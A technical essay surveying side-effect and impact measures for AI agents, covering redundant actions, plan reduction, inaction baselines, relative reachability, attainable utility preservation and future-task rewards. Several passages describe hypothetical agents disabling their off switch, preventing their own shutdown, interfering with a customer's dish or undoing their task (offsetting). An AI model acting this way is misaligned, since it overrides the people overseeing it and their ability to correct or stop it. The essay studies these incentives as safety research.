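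By the paper's own definitions, profit alone does not explain the log. A physician who follows $\sigma_1$ passes up the payoff of 9 whenever the X-ray is clear. The diagnosis also earns no profit, so it is redundant under this reward, and the physician should stop without making it. To explain the log by profit, the auditor would have to add a second motive, such as not wanting to arouse suspicion. Whether an action is redundant depends on the reward.

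### The parcel robot under the refined definition

After the delivery, $V^*$ is zero, so the parcel robot has to stop. This rules out both policies that shuffle boxes but leaves routes A and B. Every action on either route leads towards the reward, and neither execution contains the other, since they pass through different places and one ends with a broken vase. The order $\prec$ therefore doesn't rank the two routes, and the robot may still break the vase.

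The order doesn't rank strategies by their number of actions either. Suppose the recipient paid exactly $1/0.81$ (about 1.23) for a delivery by route C, the five-action detour. That route would be worth $0.9^4/0.81 = 0.81$ and would tie with the other two. The refined set would keep all three, even though route C takes two more actions, because a strategy is leaner than another only if it does part of what the other does and nothing else.

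The irrevocable null action $N$ also can't represent waiting. Suppose a second parcel will reach the front door in an hour. If the robot chose $N$ in the meantime, the state would never change again and the parcel would never arrive. $V^*$ stays positive until the second delivery, so the refined set includes every greedy action. Shuffling boxes for an hour ties with standing still, provided the robot gets back to the door in time. A designer can add an ordinary "wait" action, but the refined set doesn't favour it over moving a box. Adding a small penalty to every other action would make waiting preferable.

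Stopping can even look too attractive, because in the model it stops everything else as well. If a leaking pipe reduced the robot's reward by 1 every minute, the robot could avoid the loss by choosing $N$, which would also freeze the leak. Tschantz and colleagues note that one could allow $N$ only in states where the agent could really stop. This would solve the problem with the leak, but the robot would still have no reason to spend the hour standing still.

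### Removing actions from a finished plan

The definition of the refined set depends on the best achievable value, which many planning programs never compute. They search for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, because finding the best one would take too long. Most of this work is in *classical planning*, where the starting state is known, each action has only one possible outcome, and an action is possible only when its preconditions hold. A program that accepts any working plan doesn't penalise delay, so needless actions can appear anywhere in the plan.

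*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) reports how common redundant actions are in plans from programs built for speed. In two extreme cases, 50 per cent of one program's actions in a data-network domain and 55 per cent of another's in a hiking domain were redundant.

The running example has four blocks on a table and a mechanical arm that can hold one block at a time. The goal is to have block B on block A. One plan that works is to pick up C, stack it on D, pick up B and stack it on A.

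Removing any single action breaks this plan. Without "pick up C", the arm has nothing to stack on D. Without "stack C on D", it is still holding C and can't pick up B. The last two actions are needed to reach the goal. But they can reach it on their own, so the two actions with block C can be removed together. A test that removes one action at a time would miss this redundancy.

Fink and Yang drew the distinction in 1992, as Salerno and colleagues recount. A plan is *well justified* if removing any one action makes it fail, and *perfectly justified* if removing any group of actions makes it fail. The block plan is well justified but not perfectly justified.

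Making a plan well justified takes only polynomial time, but deciding whether any group of its actions can be removed is NP-complete. A plan of $n$ actions has $2^n - 1$ such groups. NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every plan, and that finding one would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems.

A greedy method, also from Fink and Yang, avoids the search. It goes through the plan from the start, removing an action and every later action that has become impossible. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, the method leaves those actions out. Otherwise it puts them back and moves on to the next action. In the block plan, removing "pick up C" makes "stack C on D" impossible, so the method removes both and keeps the two useful actions.

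The greedy method can miss a shorter plan, even when it leaves nothing removable. Salerno and colleagues give an abstract example that one can picture as three lamps, all off at the start, which a robot has to switch on. A switch works only if the lamps it controls are in the opposite position. The robot's plan is:

1. Switch on lamps 1 and 2 together.
2. Switch off lamps 1 and 2 together.
3. Switch on lamp 1.
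4. Switch on lamp 3.
5. Switch on lamp 2.

The greedy method removes action 1, along with action 2, which is impossible without it, and keeps the other three. The resulting plan is perfectly justified, because each lamp needs its own switch. But actions 1 and 4 alone would have lit all three lamps. Salerno and colleagues use the example to warn against deleting loops first. Actions 1 and 2 together return the room to its starting state, so they look redundant, but the shortest version of the plan needs action 1.

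### Finding the cheapest version of a plan

The *minimal reduction* of a plan is the lowest-cost perfectly justified plan that can be made by deleting actions from it. Salerno and colleagues find it by giving a planner a new task. A counter records the position in the old plan. At each position, the planner either applies the old action at its original cost or skips it at no cost, and both choices advance the counter by one. The solutions to the new task are exactly the working plans that can be made by deleting actions from the old plan. If every action has a positive cost, the lowest-cost solution is therefore the minimal reduction.

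Zero-cost actions need special treatment because a plan can have the lowest possible cost and still contain any number of them. Salerno and colleagues give each zero-cost action a cost of 1 and multiply all other costs by a factor large enough that removing one action with a real cost lowers the total more than removing all the zero-cost ones. If a plan has three zero-cost actions and the lowest cost among its other actions is 0.5, any factor above 6 achieves this. The single sum is meant to rank plans lexicographically, by lower cost and then by fewer zero-cost actions, but the factor doesn't guarantee this order when two versions of a plan differ only slightly in cost. With a factor of 6.1, a version that costs 0.5 and keeps all three zero-cost actions scores $3.05 + 3 = 6.05$. A version that costs 0.6 and keeps none scores 3.66, so the program would choose it although it costs more. The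 factor would have to be above 30 here to put cost first.

Although the problem is NP-complete, Salerno and colleagues report that their methods handle plans of more than 3,000 steps within a few seconds.

Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, adapted the encoding to cases where a new budget no longer covers the whole plan and some goals may have to be dropped. They give each goal a utility and look for the actions that, kept in their original order, achieve the most utility within the budget. They write this as an integer linear program, with linear constraints on variables that here can only be 0 or 1.

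The refined model tracks each fact only at the steps where an action could change it, instead of at every step. It uses 86 to 99.5 per cent fewer variables, depending on the domain, and solves the median problem 6.3 times faster. At each of three budgets, it solved all 266 test problems within the 30-minute limit, including some with plans of up to 3,537 actions, while the earlier model solved 255.

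These figures are for a different problem from minimal reduction. Del Toro and colleagues maximise utility alone, so if the budget covers the whole plan, that plan is already optimal, even with its redundant actions. Any shorter version that reaches the same goals ties with it. To get the shorter version, one would have to add a second objective of minimising cost among plans of equal utility.

### Why deleting actions may not give the shortest plan

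A minimal reduction can still be much longer than necessary, because deletion can't introduce an action that the plan lacks. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, describe a nine-action plan in which a lift takes one passenger from floor 2 to floor 3 and then another from floor 1 to floor 2. Removing any group of these actions leaves a passenger stranded. But if a second lift is already waiting on floor 1, it can carry the second passenger in three actions. The first lift then doesn't have to come back down, so the new plan has seven actions.

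The parcel robot could have the same problem. If a planning program returns route C, all five of its actions are needed to get to the desk, so the plan is perfectly justified. Deleting actions from it cannot produce the three-action route B.

Deleting actions can also make side effects worse. Suppose the robot plans to lift the vase, set it on a shelf and then take route A. The goal concerns only the parcel, so lifting the vase and setting it down are together redundant, and the minimal reduction omits both. The robot then knocks the vase over. By this definition, a precaution that protects something outside the goal is always redundant unless it also helps achieve the goal.

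### When not intervening earns more

In the work on plans and in Tschantz and colleagues' MDPs, leaving out a redundant action loses nothing and at best saves some effort. In a causal model, when an agent leaves a variable alone, its usual causes set it, and this can earn more reward than intervening. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, study an agent that can observe some variables and then set others, overriding their usual causes. The variables it sets, together with those it observes before setting each one, are the *scope* of its policy.

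The agent knows the causal graph, meaning which variables affect which others, but not the exact mechanisms. Roughly, a scope is redundant if the agent could drop some of the scope's interventions or observations and still achieve the same maximum expected reward in every environment that fits the graph.

Lee and Bareinboim prove that the graph alone is enough to test for redundancy when the policy's behaviour is otherwise held fixed. Every variable the agent sets must have a causal path to the reward, given everything else the agent sets. Every variable it observes when choosing an action must be connected to the reward by a path other than through that action, even after accounting for the other observations that inform the action.

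An optimal agent may need even less information. Suppose it observes $C$, sets $X_1$ as a fixed function of $C$, and then sets $X_2$. It doesn't need to observe $X_1$ before setting $X_2$, because it can work out $X_1$ from $C$.

Their main example shows the harm unnecessary interventions can do. All variables are 0 or 1, and $C$ is a fair coin toss that the agent can see. Normally $X_1$ equals $C$, but noise flips it with probability 0.2. Normally $X_2$ equals a second fair coin toss, which the agent can't see, but $X_2$ flips if $X_1$ and $C$ differ. The reward is 1 if $X_2$ matches the hidden coin or $C$ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

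| Variables the agent sets | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| $X_1$ | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.75 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.75 |

If the agent sets nothing, it misses the reward only when $C$ is 0 and the noise flips $X_1$, which happens with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.1$. If it sets $X_1$ equal to $C$, it removes the noise, so $X_2$ always matches the hidden coin and the reward is certain. But if it sets $X_2$, it has to guess the coin. It then always gets the reward when $C$ is 1 and gets it half the time when $C$ is 0, for an overall probability of 0.75.

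Setting both variables is redundant because, once the agent sets $X_2$, $X_1$ can no longer affect the reward. Dropping the intervention on $X_1$ leaves the expected reward at 0.75. Dropping the intervention on $X_2$ instead raises it to 1, because the usual mechanism behind $X_2$ depends on the hidden coin, which the agent can't observe. An agent that always sets every variable it can would never get an expected reward above 0.75, however long it learned, and would do worse than one that never intervened.

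The graph in this example allows 15 scopes. Lee and Bareinboim show that only two are non-redundant and also have no alternative that does at least as well in every environment and better in some. One sets $X_1$ after observing $C$, and the other sets $X_2$ after observing $C$. The second yields less reward here, but it can yield more in other environments with the same graph.

For the parcel robot, the causal test gives the same result as $\mathrm{opt}^*$. Moving boxes after the delivery has no causal path to the reward, so this intervention is redundant. The choice of route has such a path, because route C would delay the reward. The robot therefore has to choose a route, and either A or B satisfies the test.

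## What an unchanged environment is compared with

To rank route B above route A, the parcel robot needs a baseline with which to compare the effects of each.

Naiff and Goel review three possible baselines: the state in which the agent started, the course of events if it had never acted, and the course of events if it does nothing from now on. In a room where only the robot moves things, all three lead to the choice of route B. They give different results once people, machines or the wind also change things.

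### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s_0$. It requires no prediction, but it counts every later difference as a change, whoever caused it.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this baseline in a small grid world modelled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt, so the two routes tie.

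An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 0 means taking the dish away and 1 is the best possible behaviour. With a penalty for options lost since the starting state, the score fell to 0. The agent took the dish away to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change.

One penalty avoided this by accident. It measured only how hard it would be to return to the exact starting state. That is impossible in this world whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the work for DeepMind's safety blog, describes the result as equivalent to a penalty for movement. The penalty therefore favoured fewer actions, and since both routes were equally long, it gave the agent no reason to touch the dish.

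Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later defined this kind of interference exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the side-effect term remains. If some policy then scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an *interference incentive*. The parcel robot is in this position after its delivery, when every later reward is zero.

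### When less change takes more actions

Suppose that after the delivery, someone in the office takes ten books off a shelf to use. A robot that compares the room with its starting state can reduce the difference by putting each book back. This takes twenty actions if picking up a book and shelving it are one action each. Returning the books therefore satisfies the preference for less change but goes against the preference for fewer actions.

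Reshelving loses no more reward than shuffling boxes did, so the robot has no incentive to avoid it unless the reward includes a small penalty for each action.

Before the delivery, the reward can provide some protection against interference. In the 2020 version of the sushi test, the agent had to take a longer path to reach the dish. An agent with an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, but no baseline, still interfered once per episode. An agent using a strict tie-break would have left the dish alone, because discounting makes the longer path suboptimal.

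If a designer ranks fewer actions above less change, the parcel robot stops after its delivery and leaves the books alone. But this order doesn't help in the 2018 sushi test. Both routes take the same number of steps and neither includes a redundant step, so the measure of change breaks the tie. With the starting state as its baseline, that measure favours the route that removes the dish.

An agent that keeps everything in its starting state can also prevent improvements. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, calculate the value of letting people act without an agent in a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares. People have already brought the state close to the square they like best, and they keep moving it closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the starting state forever is worth about 4.1 on average, while letting people continue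 without an agent is worth about 7.8. The numbers come from arbitrary settings, but any world that people are still improving has such a gap.

### The world in which the agent never acted

The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would eat the sushi in that case too, so the eaten dish no longer counts as a change. If the environment is deterministic and the measure of change is never negative, doing nothing scores zero, and no action can score lower.

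This baseline has a different problem, called *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels its own effects. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off and then has time left over. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the rescued vase counts as a change. The agent can collect its reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

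Five of the eight penalties tested with this baseline produced that behaviour, although an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1. Two penalties that counted only irreversible losses did not produce it. Taking a vase off a belt can be reversed, so they did not penalise the rescue, and the agent had no penalty to cancel.

The parcel robot could do the same. If it had never acted, the parcel would still be at the front door. Suppose the robot can pick the parcel up again after delivering it. Carrying it back does not reduce the robot's reward and brings the room closer to the baseline, so a robot that breaks ties by minimising the final difference would deliver the parcel and then return it.

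Some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Closing the door undoes an effect that was only a means to the task, unlike putting the rescued vase back on the belt, which defeats the task's purpose.

They suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. If the parcel robot received a small reward at every step while the parcel was on the desk, carrying it away would lose reward and no longer be optimal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent with continuing rewards has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The parcel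 robot would also have a reason to stop the recipient from taking the parcel home.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Krakovna (Vika, 2020), proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the delivery, the baseline would include the parcel on the desk, so returning it would count as a change. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, not hints along the way. A restart could also hide damage already under way, so at each restart the agent must predict the delayed effects of its actions.

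Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from other effects, which it may undo. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. This gives it a reason to close a door it has just opened, but not to reverse something it did long ago. Old changes are more dangerous to undo because people may have made decisions that depend on them. The compromise still allows bad offsetting within the period and does not count effects that appear after it.

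### Armstrong and Levinstein's machine that might not start

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the machine never switched on. As in Armstrong's 2012 sketch, the start signal travels over an unreliable wire. They write $X$ for the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ for the event that it doesn't. $X$ is almost certain, but $\neg X$ must remain possible so that the machine can work out what would probably follow from it. They also suggest keeping the machine in a sealed box so that people can't tell whether it is on. Any visible difference between the two cases then comes from the machine's decisions rather than its presence.

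Every action moves atoms, and small differences can grow. In their example, a machine serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which changes the result of a very close election. They don't want to count this as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. So they compare the probabilities of different futures before the event, and describe those futures coarsely.

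The description consists of the answers to a huge number of varied questions, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of answers in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The machine only estimates the probability of each answer, so nobody has to measure the answers themselves. The hope is that a machine could not gain great power without changing some of them.

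Taken literally, this formula can miss large changes. With billions of questions, any exact list of answers may be extremely improbable with or without the machine. The largest difference in probability is then close to zero even if the machine changes most of the answers. Naiff and Goel's version avoids this by comparing the answers themselves and taking the expected value of the largest difference.

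The choice of questions also matters. Naiff and Goel recount an argument against simply tracking large physical objects. A machine might calculate that it had slightly unbalanced the Earth and would noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years, and killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider *undetectability* as a sign of low impact. If no trace remains of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little effect on the present. For a machine, they ask what share of all the data about some future moment an ideal observer would need to tell whether the machine had been on. A larger share means a smaller impact. Their formula uses this share as the penalty $R$. This gets the sign wrong, because subtracting the share would favour a machine that is easy to detect.

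#### Letting the intended effect through

A machine that must leave the world as it would otherwise have been can't do anything useful, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to exempt the effect people want.

One approach is to exempt the machine's output from the penalty. If the machine sends a message $O$, the penalty compares the world given $X$ and $O$ with the world given $\neg X$ and $O$. A backup device that sends random messages makes it possible, if unlikely, for $O$ to appear without the machine. The penalty discourages the machine from affecting the world by any other route, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

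Another approach is to exempt one result from the penalty. Suppose the machine recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the machine is off, a stock is chosen at random instead. Its owners later announce whether the chosen stock did best. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the machine. The machine can make this outcome much more likely, but the world that follows should look like one in which the owners were lucky.

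The third method uses two machines to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each optimises only for the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has little impact. In fact both machines are almost certainly on, so the laser hits. The method fails if the machines can observe each other, because each must then act on an assumption it can detect is false.

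In their proposal, the machine would do nothing without these exemptions. Under a tie-break the reward comes first, so the agent does the task anyway, but an exemption could stop it from undoing the task afterwards. For example, the parcel robot could compare its room with one in which a courier had brought the parcel to the desk. The delivered parcel would then not count as a change, but the broken vase still would.

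#### Averages and particular cases

Comparing probabilities helps with chaotic events such as the election, but it can hide interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and, in 10 per cent of cases, knocks over a vase. They want the agent to let this happen in those cases and to leave the vase intact in the others.

Suppose the agent always catches the vase when the person bumps into it, and itself breaks the vase in one ninth of the remaining cases. The vase still breaks with probability $0.9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.1$, so comparing probabilities shows no difference, although the agent has changed the outcome in a fifth of all cases.

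Catching this requires holding chance fixed, as Tschantz and colleagues did with their contingencies, and asking what would have happened on this particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues propose this but don't know how to do it outside a simulator. Holding chance fixed also brings back the problem of the apricots, because on that occasion the breakfast did decide the election.

Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic environments a penalty may either stop the agent from acting at all or be too weak to prevent damage. A tie-break among optimal policies can't stop the agent from doing its task. But if each policy leads to different weather, differences in weather may determine which one counts as the least change, regardless of what happens to the vase.

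### Doing nothing at this step

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change counts once, when the agent makes it. After the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is safe in the baseline too, so putting it back would count as a new change. All eight penalties passed the vase test with this baseline.

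The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on the last step. In its simplest form, it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break whether or not the agent does anything more, so the comparison shows no difference when it breaks. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates the future from both states on the assumption that the agent does nothing further. The vase then breaks in only one simulation, and the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

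Rollouts give the agent no reason to prevent the harm later. Vika gives the example of a car that accelerates on a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. In the rollout the car keeps rolling and hits the pedestrian, so the agent receives the penalty for accelerating whether or not it brakes later. By the time it could brake, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking may add one because it departs from the default.

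A rollout can also penalise harmless plans, because it simulates the agent stopping after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but, in the simulation, can't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Each baseline goes wrong in a different one of these cases:

| Baseline | Dish on its way to a customer | Vase rescued from a belt | Door opened on the way out |
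|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it away | keeps it safe | closes it |
| No action since the start | leaves it | puts it back | closes it |
| No action at this step | leaves it | keeps it safe | leaves it open |

The entries show what a typical penalty for lost options encourages. A strict tie-break would do less to make the agent close the door or brake for the pedestrian. If either action delays the reward, the safe policy isn't optimal under discounting, so a tie-break can't select it, whatever the baseline.

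### When doing nothing is harmful

Both inaction baselines depend on doing nothing being a sensible standard of comparison. Lindner and colleagues point out that it isn't for a car on a motorway, because a driver who does nothing will probably crash. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, since the agent may have taken over from a person while the car was already moving.

A harmful baseline can hide smaller harms. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

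If doing nothing would cause harm, using it as the baseline can rank the more harmful policy first. Suppose a surgical robot is halfway through an operation and can finish it in two equally rewarded ways, one of which damages a nerve. If the robot did nothing, the patient would die. A measure that counts every difference from that outcome could score the operation that damages the nerve as having the smaller side effect, because a fully healthy patient differs more from a dead one. A measure that counts only losses relative to the baseline would be zero for both, so it would not break the tie.

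One remedy is to replace doing nothing as the baseline with a safe default, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues note that experts would have to design this default for each task, which takes time and isn't always possible. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, not to be safe, and they don't count bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause as its side effects. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen, Vika replied that specifying this usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

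That reasoning is convincing for an agent that never started, but less so for one that is already driving. If it lets go of the wheel, the crash is partly a result of its decision to drive. "The agent does nothing" and "there is no agent" are different baselines, and Marklund and colleagues distinguish them by giving the environment separate transition probabilities for the case in which nobody deploys the agent. They use this case to judge whether an agent does more harm than good, but it could also serve as a baseline for measuring change. Without the agent, a person would still be driving and the coffee would still be in the cup, so the spill would count as a change.

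This comparison is difficult because it requires predicting what people would have done without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein met this problem in their example of a machine switched on by a signal sent through an unreliable wire. If the signal failed, the builders would probably try again, so the machine would be comparing the world with one in which it had started a little later.

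## Measuring change by the options that are lost

Besides a baseline, an impact measure needs a way to calculate how far the world has moved from it. Counting the features that differ is simplest, but it treats a box in the middle of the floor the same as a box stuck in a corner, although only the first can be pushed back. Three proposals published between 2018 and 2020 instead compare what the agent can still do from each state. Breaking a vase rules out every future that contains the vase, while moving a box that can be pushed back rules out almost none.

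We can compare what each proposal gives for the broken vase by reducing the parcel robot's room to two states, vase intact and vase broken. The robot can break an intact vase in one step but can't repair a broken one. The discount factor is 0.9. The baseline is the room with the vase intact and the parcel delivered by a courier.

### Relative reachability

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues defined the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ as

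$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for these steps. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The agent can compute it recursively, starting from $R(y;y) = 1$:

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y$$

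*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline state $s'$:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\right)$$

With the vase intact, the robot has a reachability of 1 for the intact state and 0.9 for the broken one. With the vase broken, these become 0 and 1. The first value falls by 1. The second rises, and the formula counts a rise as 0, so the broken vase scores $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$.

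One of the penalties in the sushi test measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, so it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. Breaking an egg therefore gets the same penalty as setting the kitchen on fire, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020. This penalty cannot break ties when the task itself requires an irreversible action. If every optimal policy for making an omelette breaks an egg, they all get the maximum penalty, whether or not they also burn down the kitchen.

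Relative reachability rises more and more slowly as damage accumulates. Suppose a room has many vases, each either intact or broken, and $\gamma_r = 1$. Breaking one vase halves the number of reachable states, which gives a score of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the score to 0.75, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A tie-break would still spare the tenth vase, because any difference decides between tied policies, but a penalty subtracted from the reward would barely protect it.

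### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the value of goals instead of the reachability of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which need not include what people really want. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best achievable value under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the null action. The penalty for an action is

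$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Because of the division by the scale, doubling all the auxiliary rewards makes no difference. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent can estimate every $Q_i$ by Q-learning, which corrects a table of action values after each step. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge.

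In the parcel robot example, one auxiliary goal could give a reward of 1 for every step that starts with the vase intact, and another could give a reward of 1 for every step that starts with it broken.

| Auxiliary goal | Value of doing nothing | Value of knocking the vase over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Vase broken | 8.1 | 9 | +0.9 |

The penalty is $9 + 0.9 = 9.9$ and the scale is 18.1, so the broken vase scores about 0.55. If only losses counted, it would score 0.50.

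#### Why gains count too

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, so that people can still switch the agent off and correct it. This means penalising even gains that nobody minds, such as becoming better at what people want. Suppose somebody is about to switch off the parcel robot after its delivery. The robot has no more reward to earn, so disabling the switch ties with leaving it alone. An agent that stays on can pursue more goals than one that is off, so disabling the switch is a gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for both choices and leave them tied, whereas a penalty on every change breaks the tie in favour of leaving the switch alone.

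This works only if the comparison extends far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it idles on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so comparing disabling with idling one step ahead gives a penalty of at most 1. Comparing disabling with the shutdown that would follow continued idling gives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. The agent therefore needs an inaction rollout of several steps.

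Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions in 2018, using a baseline in which the agent had never acted. With either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent disabled its off switch when only losses counted, but not when every change counted. But they warned that penalising gains can also obstruct useful changes. If the parcel robot had two equally good routes and could clear a blocked corridor on one of them, counting gains would make it take the other.

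#### Choosing the auxiliary goals

A penalty can protect the vase even if it is computed from random goals. Let a goal give a reward of $u$ per step with the vase intact and $v$ per step with it broken, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. If $u$ is larger, knocking the vase over lowers the attainable value by $9(u - v)$. If $v$ is larger, knocking it over raises the attainable value by $0.9(v - u)$. Almost every random goal therefore produces some penalty, and the typical loss is ten times the typical gain.

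If the designer chose only goals that depend on where the robot stands, there would be no penalty for disturbing the vase, and routes A and B would still tie. Lindner and colleagues object that AUP leaves designers to choose value functions that reflect what matters, and that they can get these wrong just as they can get the reward wrong. Turner and colleagues suggest reusing goals from earlier training. An agent that had learned to handle vases and then to clean would be penalised in its next job for disturbing vases or making a mess.

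### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues based their 2020 measure on the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same room afterwards. The current task ends at some point, and an unknown second task starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. Task $i$ has probability $F(i)$ and pays 1 for reaching a goal state $g_i$. During the current task, the agent receives an extra reward:

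$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach $g_i$ from $s$, and $\beta$ is the weight of future tasks. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended. Otherwise it is $1-\gamma$, which represents the chance that the task ends at this step.

If the next task is equally likely to require an intact or a broken vase, the sum is $(1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95$ with the vase intact and $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$ with it broken, so breaking the vase lowers the sum by 0.45.

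This version rewards getting closer to some goals, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose the robot can rearrange the shards into any of $k$ other patterns in one step, and every pattern is an equally likely future goal. The sum of the task values is $1.9 + 0.81k$ with the vase intact and $1 + 0.9k$ with it broken. If $k$ is more than 10, the robot scores higher by breaking the vase, because it is then one step closer to all the other patterns.

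To prevent this, and the interference with the sushi described earlier, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent. It starts the future task from the baseline state $s'$, and the real agent is paid only when both have reached the goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, so the value becomes

$$V_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

Reaching a state before the reference agent does now earns nothing extra. In the two-state room, a broken vase gives $(0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45$ and an intact one gives 0.95. The loss of 0.5 is the same as under relative reachability, and extra patterns of shards can't reverse the ranking. In deterministic environments, the two methods always create the same incentives. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that no policy there collects more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. The maximum of the two step counts is never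 smaller than the reference agent's own count, so deviating can't make the reward come sooner.

A related method in robot planning adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current one. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move coloured blocks between regions of a table. A planner that considers one task at a time puts a spare block where the next task needs space, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts the block out of the way first, which slightly raises the cost of the current task.

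### Ranking tied policies step by step

If the penalty at each step depends only on the current state and action, the agent can rank the tied policies by solving a second MDP with the same states, in which it may take only greedy actions and tries to minimise the total penalty. AUP meets this condition, and so does relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the same state can require different penalties at different times. In the sushi restaurant, a missing dish at step 3 may mean that the agent took it. By step 10 the customer would have eaten it anyway, so the penalty should be zero. The agent must therefore track the baseline state as well as the actual one, which enlarges the model from $|S|$ states to as many as $|S|^2$ pairs. In a deterministic environment, the agent can track the time step instead,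 because it determines the baseline state. If the environment changes only when the agent acts, the baseline never changes and the original states suffice.

| Measure | Loss or penalty for the broken vase | Can it rank policies using the original states? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | 0.50 | yes |
| Relative reachability, agent never acted | 0.50 | only if the baseline stays fixed |
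| AUP | 0.55 | yes |
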